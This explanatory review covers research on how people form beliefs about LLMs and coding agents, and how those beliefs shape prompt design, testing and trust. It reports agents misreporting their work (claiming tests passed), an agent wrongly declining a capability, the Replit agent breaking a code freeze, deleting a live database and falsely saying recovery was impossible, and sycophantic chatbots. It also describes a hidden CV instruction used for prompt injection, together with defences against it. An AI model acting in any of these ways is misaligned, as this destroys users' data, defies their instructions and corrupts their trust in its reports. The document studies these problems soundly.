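A subscriber who moved from ChatGPT to WildChat could have kept a belief that was true of ChatGPT but not of WildChat. The published refusal rates imply that about 60% of the 450 labelled conversations used GPT-4, compared with 24% of all WildChat conversations. Programmers may have preferred the stronger model, but some may also have associated the name "GPT-4" with ChatGPT's features.

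Even with the Python interpreter, some related beliefs were still false. The interpreter ran on OpenAI's servers, so a program that needed a database on the user's laptop would still have failed. Likewise, a product with web search may answer without searching, and one that stores notes about a user may not have stored the code from last week.

Users often can't see what features a chatbot has, because chat windows look much the same regardless. Asking the chatbot is unreliable, since it may claim abilities it lacks. Some users who received an honest refusal insisted that the chatbot was wrong, which is understandable if they had seen it make things up before. O'Brien and colleagues recommend showing a product's features outside the conversation, with icons or a standard list. They think the list should include common features that the product lacks, because users tend to assume too much.

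### Coding agents in 2026

Several kinds of request that were impossible for the chatbot in WildChat are now routine for coding assistants. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to Cursor's built-in assistant or to GitHub Copilot between September 2024 and March 2026. These assistants could read the project and run commands. About 10% of messages told the assistant to run a command or use a development tool, and 1.3% asked it to inspect a running program or its test results. One developer told the assistant to run a command in a terminal so that it could check the results itself, a request that would have counted as a misconception in WildChat.

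Developers still told the assistant things they thought it could not find out, such as that they had restarted the editor to activate a setting. Some also had the assistant write plans and progress notes to files, or write a prompt for the next chat. They evidently did not expect information from one chat to carry over to the next.

Command-line agents rely even more on running commands. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions and found that more than 45% of the agents' actions were commands, mostly for handling files and version control. Users most often wanted help understanding existing code. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so they were probably early adopters. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of 635,886 sessions on GitHub, adds that SWE-chat's method favours successful work, because developers have to save each log alongside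 their code. *AgentLogs* includes failed sessions too, though nearly all of them come from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent.

None of these studies counts mistaken expectations as O'Brien and colleagues did, so there is no current figure to compare with their 4%. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closest in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They combined SWE-chat with a newer crawl of the logs behind *Programming by Chat*, then used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 23% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming that tests had passed or an upload had succeeded. That share grew over time, even as objections became less frequent overall. The method relies on complaints, so it misses any false report that the developer believed.

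A developer can know what these agents are able to do and still be wrong about what one of them did. Because an agent can run tests, its report that they passed is easy to believe, even if it never ran them. A developer can also be wrong about what an agent can do. One agent declined to take a screenshot although it had Playwright, a browser-control tool that can take them, and a developer who took its word for this would have wrongly concluded that it couldn't. Unlike WildChat's users, people who work with coding agents can often check the session's record of commands to see whether the agent ran the tests.

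## How developers' beliefs shape the products they build on language models

A developer's misunderstanding of a chatbot mostly affects their own work, but if they build a product on an LLM, the same misunderstanding can end up in software that other people use.

These products contain prompts that the developer wrote in advance. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of how prompts change in open-source software, describes them as text stored in the code, with placeholders that the software fills in when it runs. One example prompt instructs the model to choose a link to a dataset from a list of Google search results. The software inserts the user's query and the results, and the prompt ends with the instruction that the answer "MUST contain the url link only".

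*Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts* (2025) lists several names for such software, including "promptware", "AIware" and "prompt programs". In *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that a prompt is a program if it accepts variable input and a model carries it out inside a larger application. By this definition, the link-choosing prompt is a program, but a one-off request for ChatGPT to fix a bug is not. The definition concerns the prompt's role, so a developer can accept it without sharing the program theory's assumption that the prompt will behave like ordinary code.

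### Three studies of people writing prompts

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023), 10 people who were not AI experts designed chatbots with a tool for writing and testing prompts. They tried ideas as they occurred to them, seldom tested systematically, and wrote prompts that didn't generalise beyond the cases they were working on.

Professional engineers had some of the same difficulties. For *Building Your Own Product Copilot* (2023), Parnin, Soares and colleagues interviewed 26 software engineers who were adding LLM-based assistants to their companies' products. Fourteen worked at Microsoft, as did most of the researchers. The study excluded people with extensive experience of data science or machine learning, so its participants are closer to ordinary developers than those in most research on LLMs. According to the paper, projects like these were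 the first attempt to build on AI for most software engineers at the time.

Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers with more practice. They had a median of 8.5 years of programming experience and had written a median of 10 prompt programs. Eight worked at large technology companies and six in academia. In 45-minute interviews, they talked through their most recent prompt, which 17 of them had open. The researchers recruited them through their own social networks and open-source communities, so they may not be typical.

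All three studies involved models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era or earlier. Liang and colleagues expected prompts to become less fragile as models improved, but thought developers would still have to learn each model's behaviour by running it.

### Learning one model by trial and error

Liang and colleagues describe this learning as a loop. The developer guesses from experience how the model will handle a task, writes a prompt based on that guess, reads the output, forms a new belief about the model and changes the prompt. Often the developer adds a rule to fix the failure they just saw. One participant, whose product explained code, asked for explanations that a sixth grader who knew no programming could understand. These were too long, so the participant added that sixth graders don't really like reading, and the explanations got shorter.

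A belief formed this way is about one model doing one task, and developers can reach opposite conclusions. Nine of the 20 participants put worked examples in their prompts to get better results. Three others avoided examples because they thought the model would copy them too closely. Both groups may have been right about their own products. Eleven participants, including some who had written dozens of prompts, said they were not always confident in their understanding of the model.

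Five participants asked the model to explain its output, and one said a visible "thought process" made it possible to reason about the model. This view is a version of the reasoning theory. Even an unfaithful explanation can suggest a change worth trying, as long as the developer tests the change.

In one case from Parnin and colleagues' interviews, a belief about the model clearly determined a product's design. A team wanted the model to list a project's files and folders in a strict data format. After spending a lot of time on this, the engineers noticed that the model usually drew the folders as a plain-text tree. They concluded that pushing it towards another format caused more errors, so they shipped software that reads the tree.

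Evidence this direct is rare. Neither interview study measured developers' theories and then compared the products they built. Many participants would also have rejected the program theory if asked about it. One of Parnin and colleagues' engineers said that newcomers "cannot expect deterministic responses", which many people found terrifying. The program theory seems to persist mainly as habits from ordinary programming. Its role in a particular decision usually has to be inferred, since a tight budget can lead to the same decision.

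### Testing once or many times

Software engineers normally write unit tests, each of which runs a small piece of code and checks for the expected result. Participants in Parnin and colleagues' study began this way, but the model's answers varied, so a test could fail because the wording was different. Parnin and colleagues remark that every test in these products was what programmers call "flaky", meaning that it sometimes passed and sometimes failed when nobody had changed the code.

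One engineer responded by running each test 10 times and passing it if at least 7 runs succeeded. This is better than a single run but still lenient, because a prompt that works 70% of the time would pass the test about 65% of the time. The rule makes more sense if some of the failures are good answers with unexpected wording.

One of Liang and colleagues' participants tried a prompt on three or four examples by hand, and on 50 to 100 once a proper test setup was ready. The difference matters more than it may seem to someone used to ordinary code. Suppose a developer runs a prompt 20 times and every answer is right. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

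p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Even if the prompt fails about one time in seven, the developer would therefore still have a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The same formula gives the limit for other numbers of tests.

| Test runs, all successful | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

These figures hold only if the runs are independent and the test inputs resemble what real users will type. Twenty runs of the same input show how much its answer varies, but a different input may fail every time. One of Liang and colleagues' participants described getting something that seemed really good, then finding it terrible on completely different inputs.

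More recent work shows that informal testing is still common. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) found that practitioners switched between quick intuitive checks and expensive formal benchmarks, and often assembled their test sets informally. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), another study of people who build LLM products, a participant who scored each output still said the result was ultimately "based on vibes". Some teams had an LLM grade the answers, but one participant rejected this because the grader was itself a black box.

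*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) surveyed people about "vibe-testing", or informally trying out a model to get a sense of it, and found that 82.4% had done it. When asked what they typically did, 73.5% said they tried tasks from their own work, but only 38.8% said they reran the same prompt to see whether the answer was stable. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of about 50, and the survey covered LLM users in general, so it is weak evidence about product teams.

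People who run a prompt only once may still know that its answer can vary. Someone limited to 20 runs may learn more from 20 different inputs than from repeating one. Testing also costs money. Three engineers in Parnin and colleagues' study knew they needed more tests, but one estimated that each test cost one or two cents, which added up. Another had to stop automating tests because of the expense, and the third suspended testing because it was slowing down the live product.

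### Chains of prompts

Half of Liang and colleagues' participants built products that linked several prompts together or used an agent. In ordinary software, a programmer can often test each function separately and rely on it afterwards. With a chain of prompts, small failure rates accumulate. If a product needs ten steps to go right, each step is right 98% of the time and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

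0.98^10 ≈ 0.82

So nearly one request in five fails at some step, although every step would look reliable in a short test. For the whole chain to be right 98% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

Failures are unlikely to be fully independent. If the same difficult requests cause trouble at several steps, the failures overlap and more than 82% of requests succeed. But if a developer measured the 98% by giving each step clean input, the steps may do worse on each other's output. One participant reported that two changes that worked very well separately could combine into "a terrible experience for unexplainable reasons". Ten of the 20 participants said they tested their prompts together as well as individually.

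Ordinary code can improve these odds by checking the output between steps. If it could detect every failure and rerun the step once, with an independent 98% chance of success, each step would be right 99.96% of the time and the whole chain about 99.6%. But code can detect only some failures. A link to the wrong dataset, for example, is harder to detect than an answer that isn't a web link at all.

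### A rule in the prompt or in ordinary code

The developer of the link-choosing prompt used a written rule, with "MUST" in capitals, to limit the answer to the link. Four of Liang and colleagues' participants also used capitals for emphasis, and one added a light threat, telling the model that leaking the prompt would get people into trouble and harm careers. These methods can change how often the model follows a rule, but they don't guarantee that it will. The developer could instead write a few lines of code to reject any answer that isn't one of the links in the search results, which would work whatever text the model produced.

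Some rules are hard to write as code. The same prompt requires a link from a "reputable" website, and developers use models for judgements like which websites are reputable. A reasonable design would leave that judgement to the model and put the format check in code.

Practitioners in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* put company policies, constraints and unusual cases into their prompts. One said, "if we could fix it with prompting, we did." The practitioner was comparing prompting with fine-tuning (training the model further), so although the remark sounds like the program theory, it doesn't show that the team considered ordinary code and rejected it.

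Adding rules to a prompt can also lead the model to disregard earlier ones. Eight of Liang and colleagues' participants had seen a prompt get worse during development, often in this way. When new code breaks old code, a programmer can usually step through it to find the line responsible. One participant missed being able to do this with prompts. Six resorted to changing things at random until the fault went away.

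Parnin and colleagues found teams that used both methods. Some companies sent every request through a content filter, and when this was not enough, engineers added lists of words and phrases that the product must never display. These lists reliably block the exact phrases on them, but the model can express the same idea in other words. A rule in code therefore helps only when the code can recognise what the rule forbids.

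### Why a model does not separate instructions from data

The link-choosing prompt has another weakness: the software puts search results written by strangers in the same text as the developer's instructions. If a web page contains what looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment tool that uses an LLM to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so.

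Web developers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a command into a form field meant for ordinary data, such as a name. The standard remedy, a parameterised query, sends the command and the data separately, so the database never treats what the user typed as a command. David C argues that nothing equivalent exists inside an LLM. The developer's instructions and the stranger's text both become tokens in one context, and the model predicts the next token from all of them.

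Developers can mark which part of the text is data, and AI companies can train models to prioritise the developer's instructions. Both make prompt injection less likely to succeed by changing the model's probabilities, but neither rules it out the way a parameterised query rules out SQL injection. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, and advises developers to treat it as a risk that remains after they take precautions.

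David C reports that many security professionals with experience of web applications assume that prompt injection is conceptually like SQL injection. This assumption resembles the program theory and comes from expertise in a neighbouring field. A developer who assumes this might look for a filter or product that solves the problem, then connect the model to sensitive systems. David C warns against this, but bases the claim about what professionals believe on conversations and doesn't trace any particular breach to the belief.

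Its main advice is to limit what the system can do, using safeguards that do not depend on the model. It quotes a rule of thumb from an online discussion that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, a model reading emails from strangers should not have access to tools the developer would never let a stranger use. The link-choosing program should be able to do nothing worse than choose a bad link.

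### Permissions and the Replit database

The engineers whom Parnin and colleagues studied in 2023 were building assistants, many of which could do little more than give advice. One engineer said it would be dangerous to let the assistant set things up without the user's intervention. Another found it scary to give AI power over Windows, which runs in nuclear power plants. This caution about permissions fits the engineers' experience that the models were unpredictable.

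In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform for "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and an agent writes it. In a widely reported accident, the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It did so during what Lemkin's posts described as a "code and action freeze". According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he had told it not to change any code without permission.

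The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, because the agent could still delete the data. If its database account had lacked delete permission, the database would have rejected the command. Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it almost at once. He then wrote that "there is no way to enforce a code freeze" in such apps.

Lemkin's reaction suggests he had expected the instruction to work like a lock. He asked how anyone could use the tool in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". But nobody recorded what he believed before the accident, and he may simply have thought the risk was small. Replit, not Lemkin, designed the system that let the agent change live data, and the company advertised itself as the safest place for vibe coding.

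Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Previously, the same database had served both purposes. According to Replit's current documentation, *Development and production databases*, the agent can read a copy of the live database but can't change the original. The agent can still restructure the development database, for example by deleting a column, and publishing the app applies that change to the live one. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user to approve them, so some of the protection depends on the user reading the warning.

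The agent had also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but he tried anyway and got it back. SaaStr, the business community Lemkin founded, reports that Replit responded by giving the agent access to its internal documentation so it could suggest restoring an earlier version. Access to the documentation makes a correct answer more likely but does not guarantee one, whereas the new database permission blocks deletions. Lemkin told Fortune that all AIs "lie" and that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's statement. His explanation draws on the mind theory, but it led him to a sound precaution.

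### Changing the model

A prompt refined by trial and error suits the model it was refined on. When the provider replaces that model, the developer's beliefs may not hold for the new one, including beliefs they never wrote down. One of Liang and colleagues' participants said that a minor version change "broke almost everything" and forced the team to rewrite many prompts. Another participant's code for extracting part of the model's answer failed when a new model used a different format. Under the program theory, both changes should have been routine, since programmers expect a minor update to ordinary software to leave existing features working.

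*When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications move from one model to another. The researchers read a sample of developers' code changes, found 180 genuine migrations, and counted how many involved something breaking.

| Provider of the old model | Breakage in migrations before shutdown | Breakage in migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 42% | 63% |
| Google | 33% | 29% |
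| OpenAI | 4% | 19% |

The paper notes that the providers rank in the same order here as they do for how much notice they gave before a shutdown. The percentages also don't measure how often a new model misinterprets an old prompt. In one common kind of breakage, the application requested a model that no longer existed and got an error, as would happen with any discontinued online service.

Other failures were harder to notice because the application hid the error, for example by showing an apologetic chat message or returning an empty result. This happened in 14 of the 180 migrations. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. After Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, another application's AI analysis failed for weeks before its developers noticed. Users accustomed to odd answers from AI may not report such faults, although the paper doesn't test this explanation.

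Developers sometimes could not switch models just by changing the name in the code, because the new model did not support the old settings. Some replacements accepted only the default temperature. A developer who had set the temperature to zero to make the output more repeatable would have to test the prompt again at the default.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how the company Tursio came to treat a new model version as a reason to retest everything. Its engineers run a set of test tasks on the new model, rewrite the prompts for the tasks that fail, and repeat until all of them pass. They then test the product's current workload and, if new failures appear, add them to the set and start again. Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and the company says this procedure cut the time to a couple of weeks. Some of that reduction may have come from the engineers' experience with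 the first migration.

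## Experiments that change people's beliefs and measure what they do

A developer who runs a prompt only once might do so because they believe it will behave like ordinary code, or because they have no money left for more tests. It is hard to tell which from interviews and chat logs, but easier from an experiment that gives randomly assigned groups different ideas about a system and then compares what they do. So far, these experiments have mostly studied students and members of the public in single sessions, and some deliberately excluded people with technical knowledge. Their results are therefore better evidence of how beliefs affect people's behaviour in general than of how they affect developers' behaviour.

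### A lesson on how a writing assistant works

Rismani and colleagues expected people who understood an LLM writing assistant to supervise it better. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such assistants and gave them up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever a participant pressed the Tab key, the software offered up to five ways to continue the text, written by GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had the model put one spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

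Before writing, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that covered the same material and also explained that an LLM produces likely continuations of the draft, that the software filters these before showing them, and that the wording of the draft and of any instructions affects the output. In a quiz afterwards, this second group did better on questions about how the assistant works.

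The better-informed group then wrote letters with more mistakes. Grammarly, an automatic writing checker, suggested more corrections per word for their letters (d = 0.67, or about two thirds of a standard deviation). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen letter from this group would have more suggested corrections per word than one from the other group about 68% of the time. The better-informed participants also accepted more faulty suggestions per word written.

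The groups otherwise worked similarly. Rismani and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people asked for suggestions, what share they accepted, how heavily they edited them, how many instructions they gave, or how much of the letter they wrote themselves. The letters were also similar in relevance, flow and tone. Participants in both groups noticed mistakes in the suggestions, so not knowing about them can't explain the result.

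Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made people trust the assistant too much. The better-informed group did rate the assistant as easier to use, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of ratings tested. One participant in that group felt able to "use the suggestions effectively or dismiss them if they are bad".

The content of the lesson may matter more. A model that predicts likely text seldom misspells a word, and participants had also just heard that the software filters its suggestions, so they had two reasons to expect clean grammar. The planted mistakes came from an extra step unrelated to how LLMs normally write. The experiment therefore tested whether a mostly correct theory helps people catch an error that the theory gives them no reason to expect. Invented facts about the employer would have been a fairer test, because people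 who understand next-token prediction have good reason to look out for them.

The statistical evidence is also fragile. Rismani and colleagues had predicted fewer errors in the better-informed group and used a one-sided test, which can't properly support a result in the opposite direction. A two-sided test of the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.025, still below the usual 0.05 threshold. But the 95% confidence interval for d runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.25, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory and did not correct for multiple tests. The number of faulty suggestions accepted per word differed significantly between the groups, but the share of accepted suggestions that were faulty did not (p = 0.084).

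In a pilot with eight people, the difference in that share was reversed. Faulty suggestions made up 22% of those accepted by people who had learned only how to use the assistant, and 11% of those accepted by people who had learned how it works. Choosing at random would have given 40%, so both pilot groups were avoiding faulty suggestions. Results from samples this small vary widely, so the pilot does not overturn the main result.

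Two other differences between the groups could have contributed. The better-informed participants watched five more minutes of video, so they may have been more tired or less attentive when they started to write. They did worse on a simple quiz question about whether the assistant used AI, which Rismani and colleagues attribute partly to the longer video. Fewer of them were also native English speakers, 10 of 24 compared with 16 of 24 in the other group. The researchers found no sign that language background affected which suggestions people accepted, but they don't describe checking whether it affected errors in the finished letters, and the writers must have made some of those errors themselves.

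The experiment is thus reasonable evidence that explaining the mechanism doesn't automatically improve oversight, but much weaker evidence that explaining it does harm.

### Machines, tools and companions

A lesson can also change what people think an LLM is. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, 2026) assigned 470 US adults without a computing background to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes, or no video. One video presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All participants then rated how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7.

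| Type of capacity | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video strengthened belief in the mind theory, though even its viewers gave emotional capacities low ratings. The effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions. The machine and tool videos did not weaken belief in the mind theory compared with no video, perhaps because most people already doubted that LLMs have feelings or bodily sensations.

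Seeing more of a mind in LLMs was not associated with trusting them more. Viewers of the tool video reported more trust in LLM output (4.77 on average) than viewers of the companion video (4.31). A campaign against humanlike descriptions of AI might therefore leave trust unchanged, or raise it if the campaign replaced them with a message about how useful the tools are.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to 604 new participants and also measured their behaviour. Participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers each. Before each answer, they read a response from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong and, independently, half contradicted themselves. For example, one response contained the claim that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, followed by the claim that the authorities had banned diving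 there.

The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to LLMs, but none of the videos had a detectable effect on overall reliance. Participants agreed with Theta about 76% of the time with no video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video. The only difference was that agreement dropped more sharply among viewers of the machine video when a response contradicted itself. Their agreement fell from 87% for consistent responses to 57% for contradictory ones, compared with a fall from 85% to 62% across all groups.

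Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the machine message may keep people vigilant. That is plausible, but extra vigilance could not be expected to improve accuracy in this experiment, because contradictory answers were as likely to be right as consistent ones. Participants agreed with 71% of Theta's correct answers and 80% of its incorrect ones, which implies that they got roughly 45% of the questions right, slightly worse than chance. The researchers had chosen obscure questions and provided no sources, so participants had little except the wording to judge by. Outside the laboratory, a contradiction is probably a better sign that an answer is wrong.

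Using Theta also affected beliefs. Among people who had seen the companion or tool video, those who rated LLMs after answering the questions rated their cognitive capacities lower than those who rated them before. A few contradictory answers may have partly corrected the impression the video gave.

### Generalising from one answer to the next

People usually learn what an LLM can do by trying it rather than by watching a video about it, and they have to guess from a handful of answers how it will handle other questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to make this guess the human generalization function.

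The researchers asked online participants how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and ranged from mathematics and law to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no change, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs that would change people's estimates. They eventually collected 18,972 examples. The changes were regular enough for software to predict them from the text of the questions.

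People's guesses matter because they decide which questions a model receives. Vafa and colleagues express a model's performance in use as

performance = Σ_x h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

Here f is the model, h(x | f) is the share of its work made up of question x, and t is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 otherwise. An ordinary benchmark fixes these shares in advance, but in everyday use they depend on what people believe about the model.

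For this reason, a more capable model can perform worse in use. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn before multivariable. A user who correctly works out the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and all its answers are right. The same user sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem and reasonably assumes it can do any mathematics. If the user then gives it equal amounts of work in the three subjects, a third of its answers are wrong.

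Vafa and colleagues combined their predictions of people's beliefs with the actual answers of several LLMs. When mistakes were cheap, larger models did better. When mistakes were expensive, the most capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them. A simple calculation shows why cost matters. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs c. Using the model is then worthwhile only if the chance b that it is right satisfies b − c(1 − b) > 0, or

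b > c / (1 + c)

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, the model is worth using only when it is right more than half the time. If a mistake does nine times as much harm, the model needs to be right more than 90% of the time. A careful user will then give it only questions it seems almost certain to answer correctly, and the outcome depends on whether the user's confidence is justified. Seeing the model answer a hard question impressively can easily make the user overconfident.

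The models in this study are now old. The participants also judged unnamed LLMs from a single answer, whereas a developer may see thousands of answers from one model. But the basic problem doesn't go away as models improve. A person who sees a current model prove a theorem may still overestimate how well it counts the entries in a spreadsheet.

More examples and feedback only sometimes help. In their experiment on ranked feeds, Popowski and colleagues gave participants practice questions and told them after each one whether they had predicted the ranking correctly. Participants then predicted correctly 85% of the time when the algorithm applied a single familiar concept much as they would have. Otherwise they were correct 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

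For example, people could predict a ranking by writing quality, even though GPT-4o had produced the scores through calculations nobody could have followed. They did much worse when posts were ranked by the proportion of their punctuation marks that were commas, a far simpler rule that hardly anyone thinks to look for. A developer who tries to work out from examples why a prompt sometimes fails could likewise miss a cause as unremarkable as the order of two items.

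Popowski and colleagues also asked participants what they thought the algorithm did. Those whose description fully matched the real rule predicted 97.5% of its choices. Nearly all the good descriptions came from people whose algorithm was easy to predict, so this result is weaker support for correcting people's theories than it appears. About 8% of all participants scored 80% or more while describing a rule that had little or nothing to do with the real one. In the feed ranked by likes, for instance, a person who looked at retweets would usually have been right, because posts with many likes tend to have many retweets too.

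### A chatbot that agrees with its user

A user can't learn much from answers that repeat what the user already thinks. LLMs often agree with people more than they should, which researchers call sycophancy. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied its effect on 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning in *Invisible Saboteurs*. These students are the closest to technical users of all the participants in these experiments.

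The students had to repair two small machine-learning programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four conceptual mistakes in each, such as a model complex enough to memorise its training data (overfitting). Each student used a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but one was told to support the student's ideas whether or not they were correct. The chatbots differed in how readily they agreed with mistakes but were not meant to differ in flattery.

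With the less agreeable chatbot, students closed an average of 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one. With the agreeable chatbot, they closed 5%, which was not significantly different from no improvement. They put about the same proportion of mistaken ideas to each chatbot and relied on each about equally often, but the agreeable one led them further astray. One student suggested an irrelevant fix, received code for it, and spent several turns trying to make that code run.

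Bo and colleagues also had the students rate 12 statements about the programs, before and after, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The less agreeable chatbot moved students' ratings toward the correct answers, especially on statements they had initially judged wrongly. The agreeable one had no such effect. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly, so the benefit was mostly in how strongly students held them.

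Those beliefs were about machine learning, but the interviews afterwards also showed how the students thought about chatbots. Twelve of the 24 saw no difference between the two chatbots, and another five noticed only differences such as tone or formatting. Several thought they had written worse prompts for the agreeable one. The students Seymour and colleagues watched using Copilot had similarly blamed themselves.

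Knowing about sycophancy did not reliably help students notice it. Twelve students told the interviewer that chatbots outside the study had given them inconsistent answers in order to agree with them, but only four of the twelve had noticed the excessive agreement during the experiment. A novice who doesn't know the right answer has trouble recognising when a chatbot is agreeing with a wrong one, which limits the usefulness of knowing that chatbots do this.

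The benefit of disagreement is probably smaller with ordinary chatbots. In this study, a separate model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to both chatbots, whereas few real products have an answer key. The researchers also encouraged students to begin with their own hypotheses, because in pilot sessions the two chatbots had behaved alike when people asked an open question, such as what was wrong with the code. This suggests that users can keep a model from simply agreeing with them by asking for a diagnosis before proposing their own.

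### Reactions to displayed reasoning

Many products now show reasoning along with an answer, and a person who holds the reasoning theory has reason to treat the displayed reasoning as evidence. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes a 2024 experiment by Rebholz, Koop and Hütter in which people estimated quantities with advice from ChatGPT. Some saw only a number, some also saw an explanation, and others could ask for one.

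Researchers measure the influence of such advice by how far people move their estimates towards it. If someone first guesses 100, reads advice of 200 and settles on 160, the advice has a weight of 60%. In this experiment, people gave ChatGPT's advice more weight than their own first estimates, whereas people in older studies often favoured their own judgement. They gave the advice still more weight when it came with an explanation or when they could ask for one.

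Participants gave the advice less weight when the explanation contained signs of poor quality, so they were not simply impressed by extra text. This is sensible even though an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, because an explanation that relies on an outdated figure is still a reason to doubt the estimate.

Explanations that are coherent but wrong are harder to catch. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, every answer from Theta came with an explanation, and people quickly discounted those that contradicted themselves, but they showed no ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A reader can check an argument for contradictions without knowing the subject, but to notice a false premise about Port Royal, they have to know something about it or look it up.

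*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research on explanations and trust in LLMs is mixed. In some studies explanations helped people match their trust to the system's reliability, and in others they inflated that trust. ChatGPT's explanations in the 2024 experiment were also short and addressed to the reader, while a current reasoning model may show pages of false starts before it answers. Some readers might take the false starts as a warning, and others might take the length as a sign of care.

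### When a better theory improves judgement

PatchLens is a browser tool that lets people without technical training look inside an LLM. It shows which words the model's internal state most resembles at each layer, and users can drag the state from one prompt into another. In the main example, a user moves part of the model's state from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, and the model then completes the Colosseum sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome". Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they swapped Texas for California inside a model.

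Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 non-experts to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an established interactive guide to how LLMs are built. All of them then took a 13-question multiple-choice test whose wrong answers included several folk theories. One question was about a chatbot with no search tools that cites a nonexistent court case. The wrong options included a wrong entry in a database (the lookup theory) and a temporary glitch (close to the program theory). The correct answer was that the model had predicted likely text, just as it does when its output is true.

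Another question quoted a model's answer that it was "99% sure" the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin. Participants had to recognise that the percentage was itself predicted text, not a measurement of the model's accuracy. Other questions asked what a chatbot is doing when it explains its own answer, and how a product with a memory feature passes old information to the model.

On the test, PatchLens users averaged 7.4 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users 8.7, where guessing would give 3.25. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers for PatchLens users to 0.3 more, so the comparison is inconclusive. Nobody took the test beforehand, so the scores don't measure how much either group learned. Most participants already used generative AI several times a week and may have known many of the answers.

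PatchLens users did worst on three topics: what is changed by examples in a prompt, the difference between confidence and correctness, and the difference between producing an answer and retrieving one. They also overestimated their understanding the most on these topics. Wording may explain part of this, because the question about examples relied on the term "weights", which the PatchLens lesson had not taught.

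One of the retrieval questions, about how a chatbot without search had reached a correct answer, is also debatable. Respondents were marked wrong if they answered that the model had applied facts and rules memorised in training, but a well-informed person might choose that answer after Anthropic's experiment on Dallas and the capital of Texas. It becomes harder to write a test with one correct theory and three mistaken ones as researchers learn more about what happens inside LLMs.

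People may learn how a chatbot works without changing how they use it. Lincroft and colleagues summarise three studies with conflicting results. Puppart and Aru (2025) found that a short lesson on how a model works and where it fails did not stop people from following incorrect recommendations, and made them ignore correct ones more often. But Clerc and colleagues (2026) found that a two-hour workshop made students better at rewording requests and judging responses. Vu, Cummings and Park (2026) found that "inoculation" training, which warns people in advance about a risk, led students to verify more.

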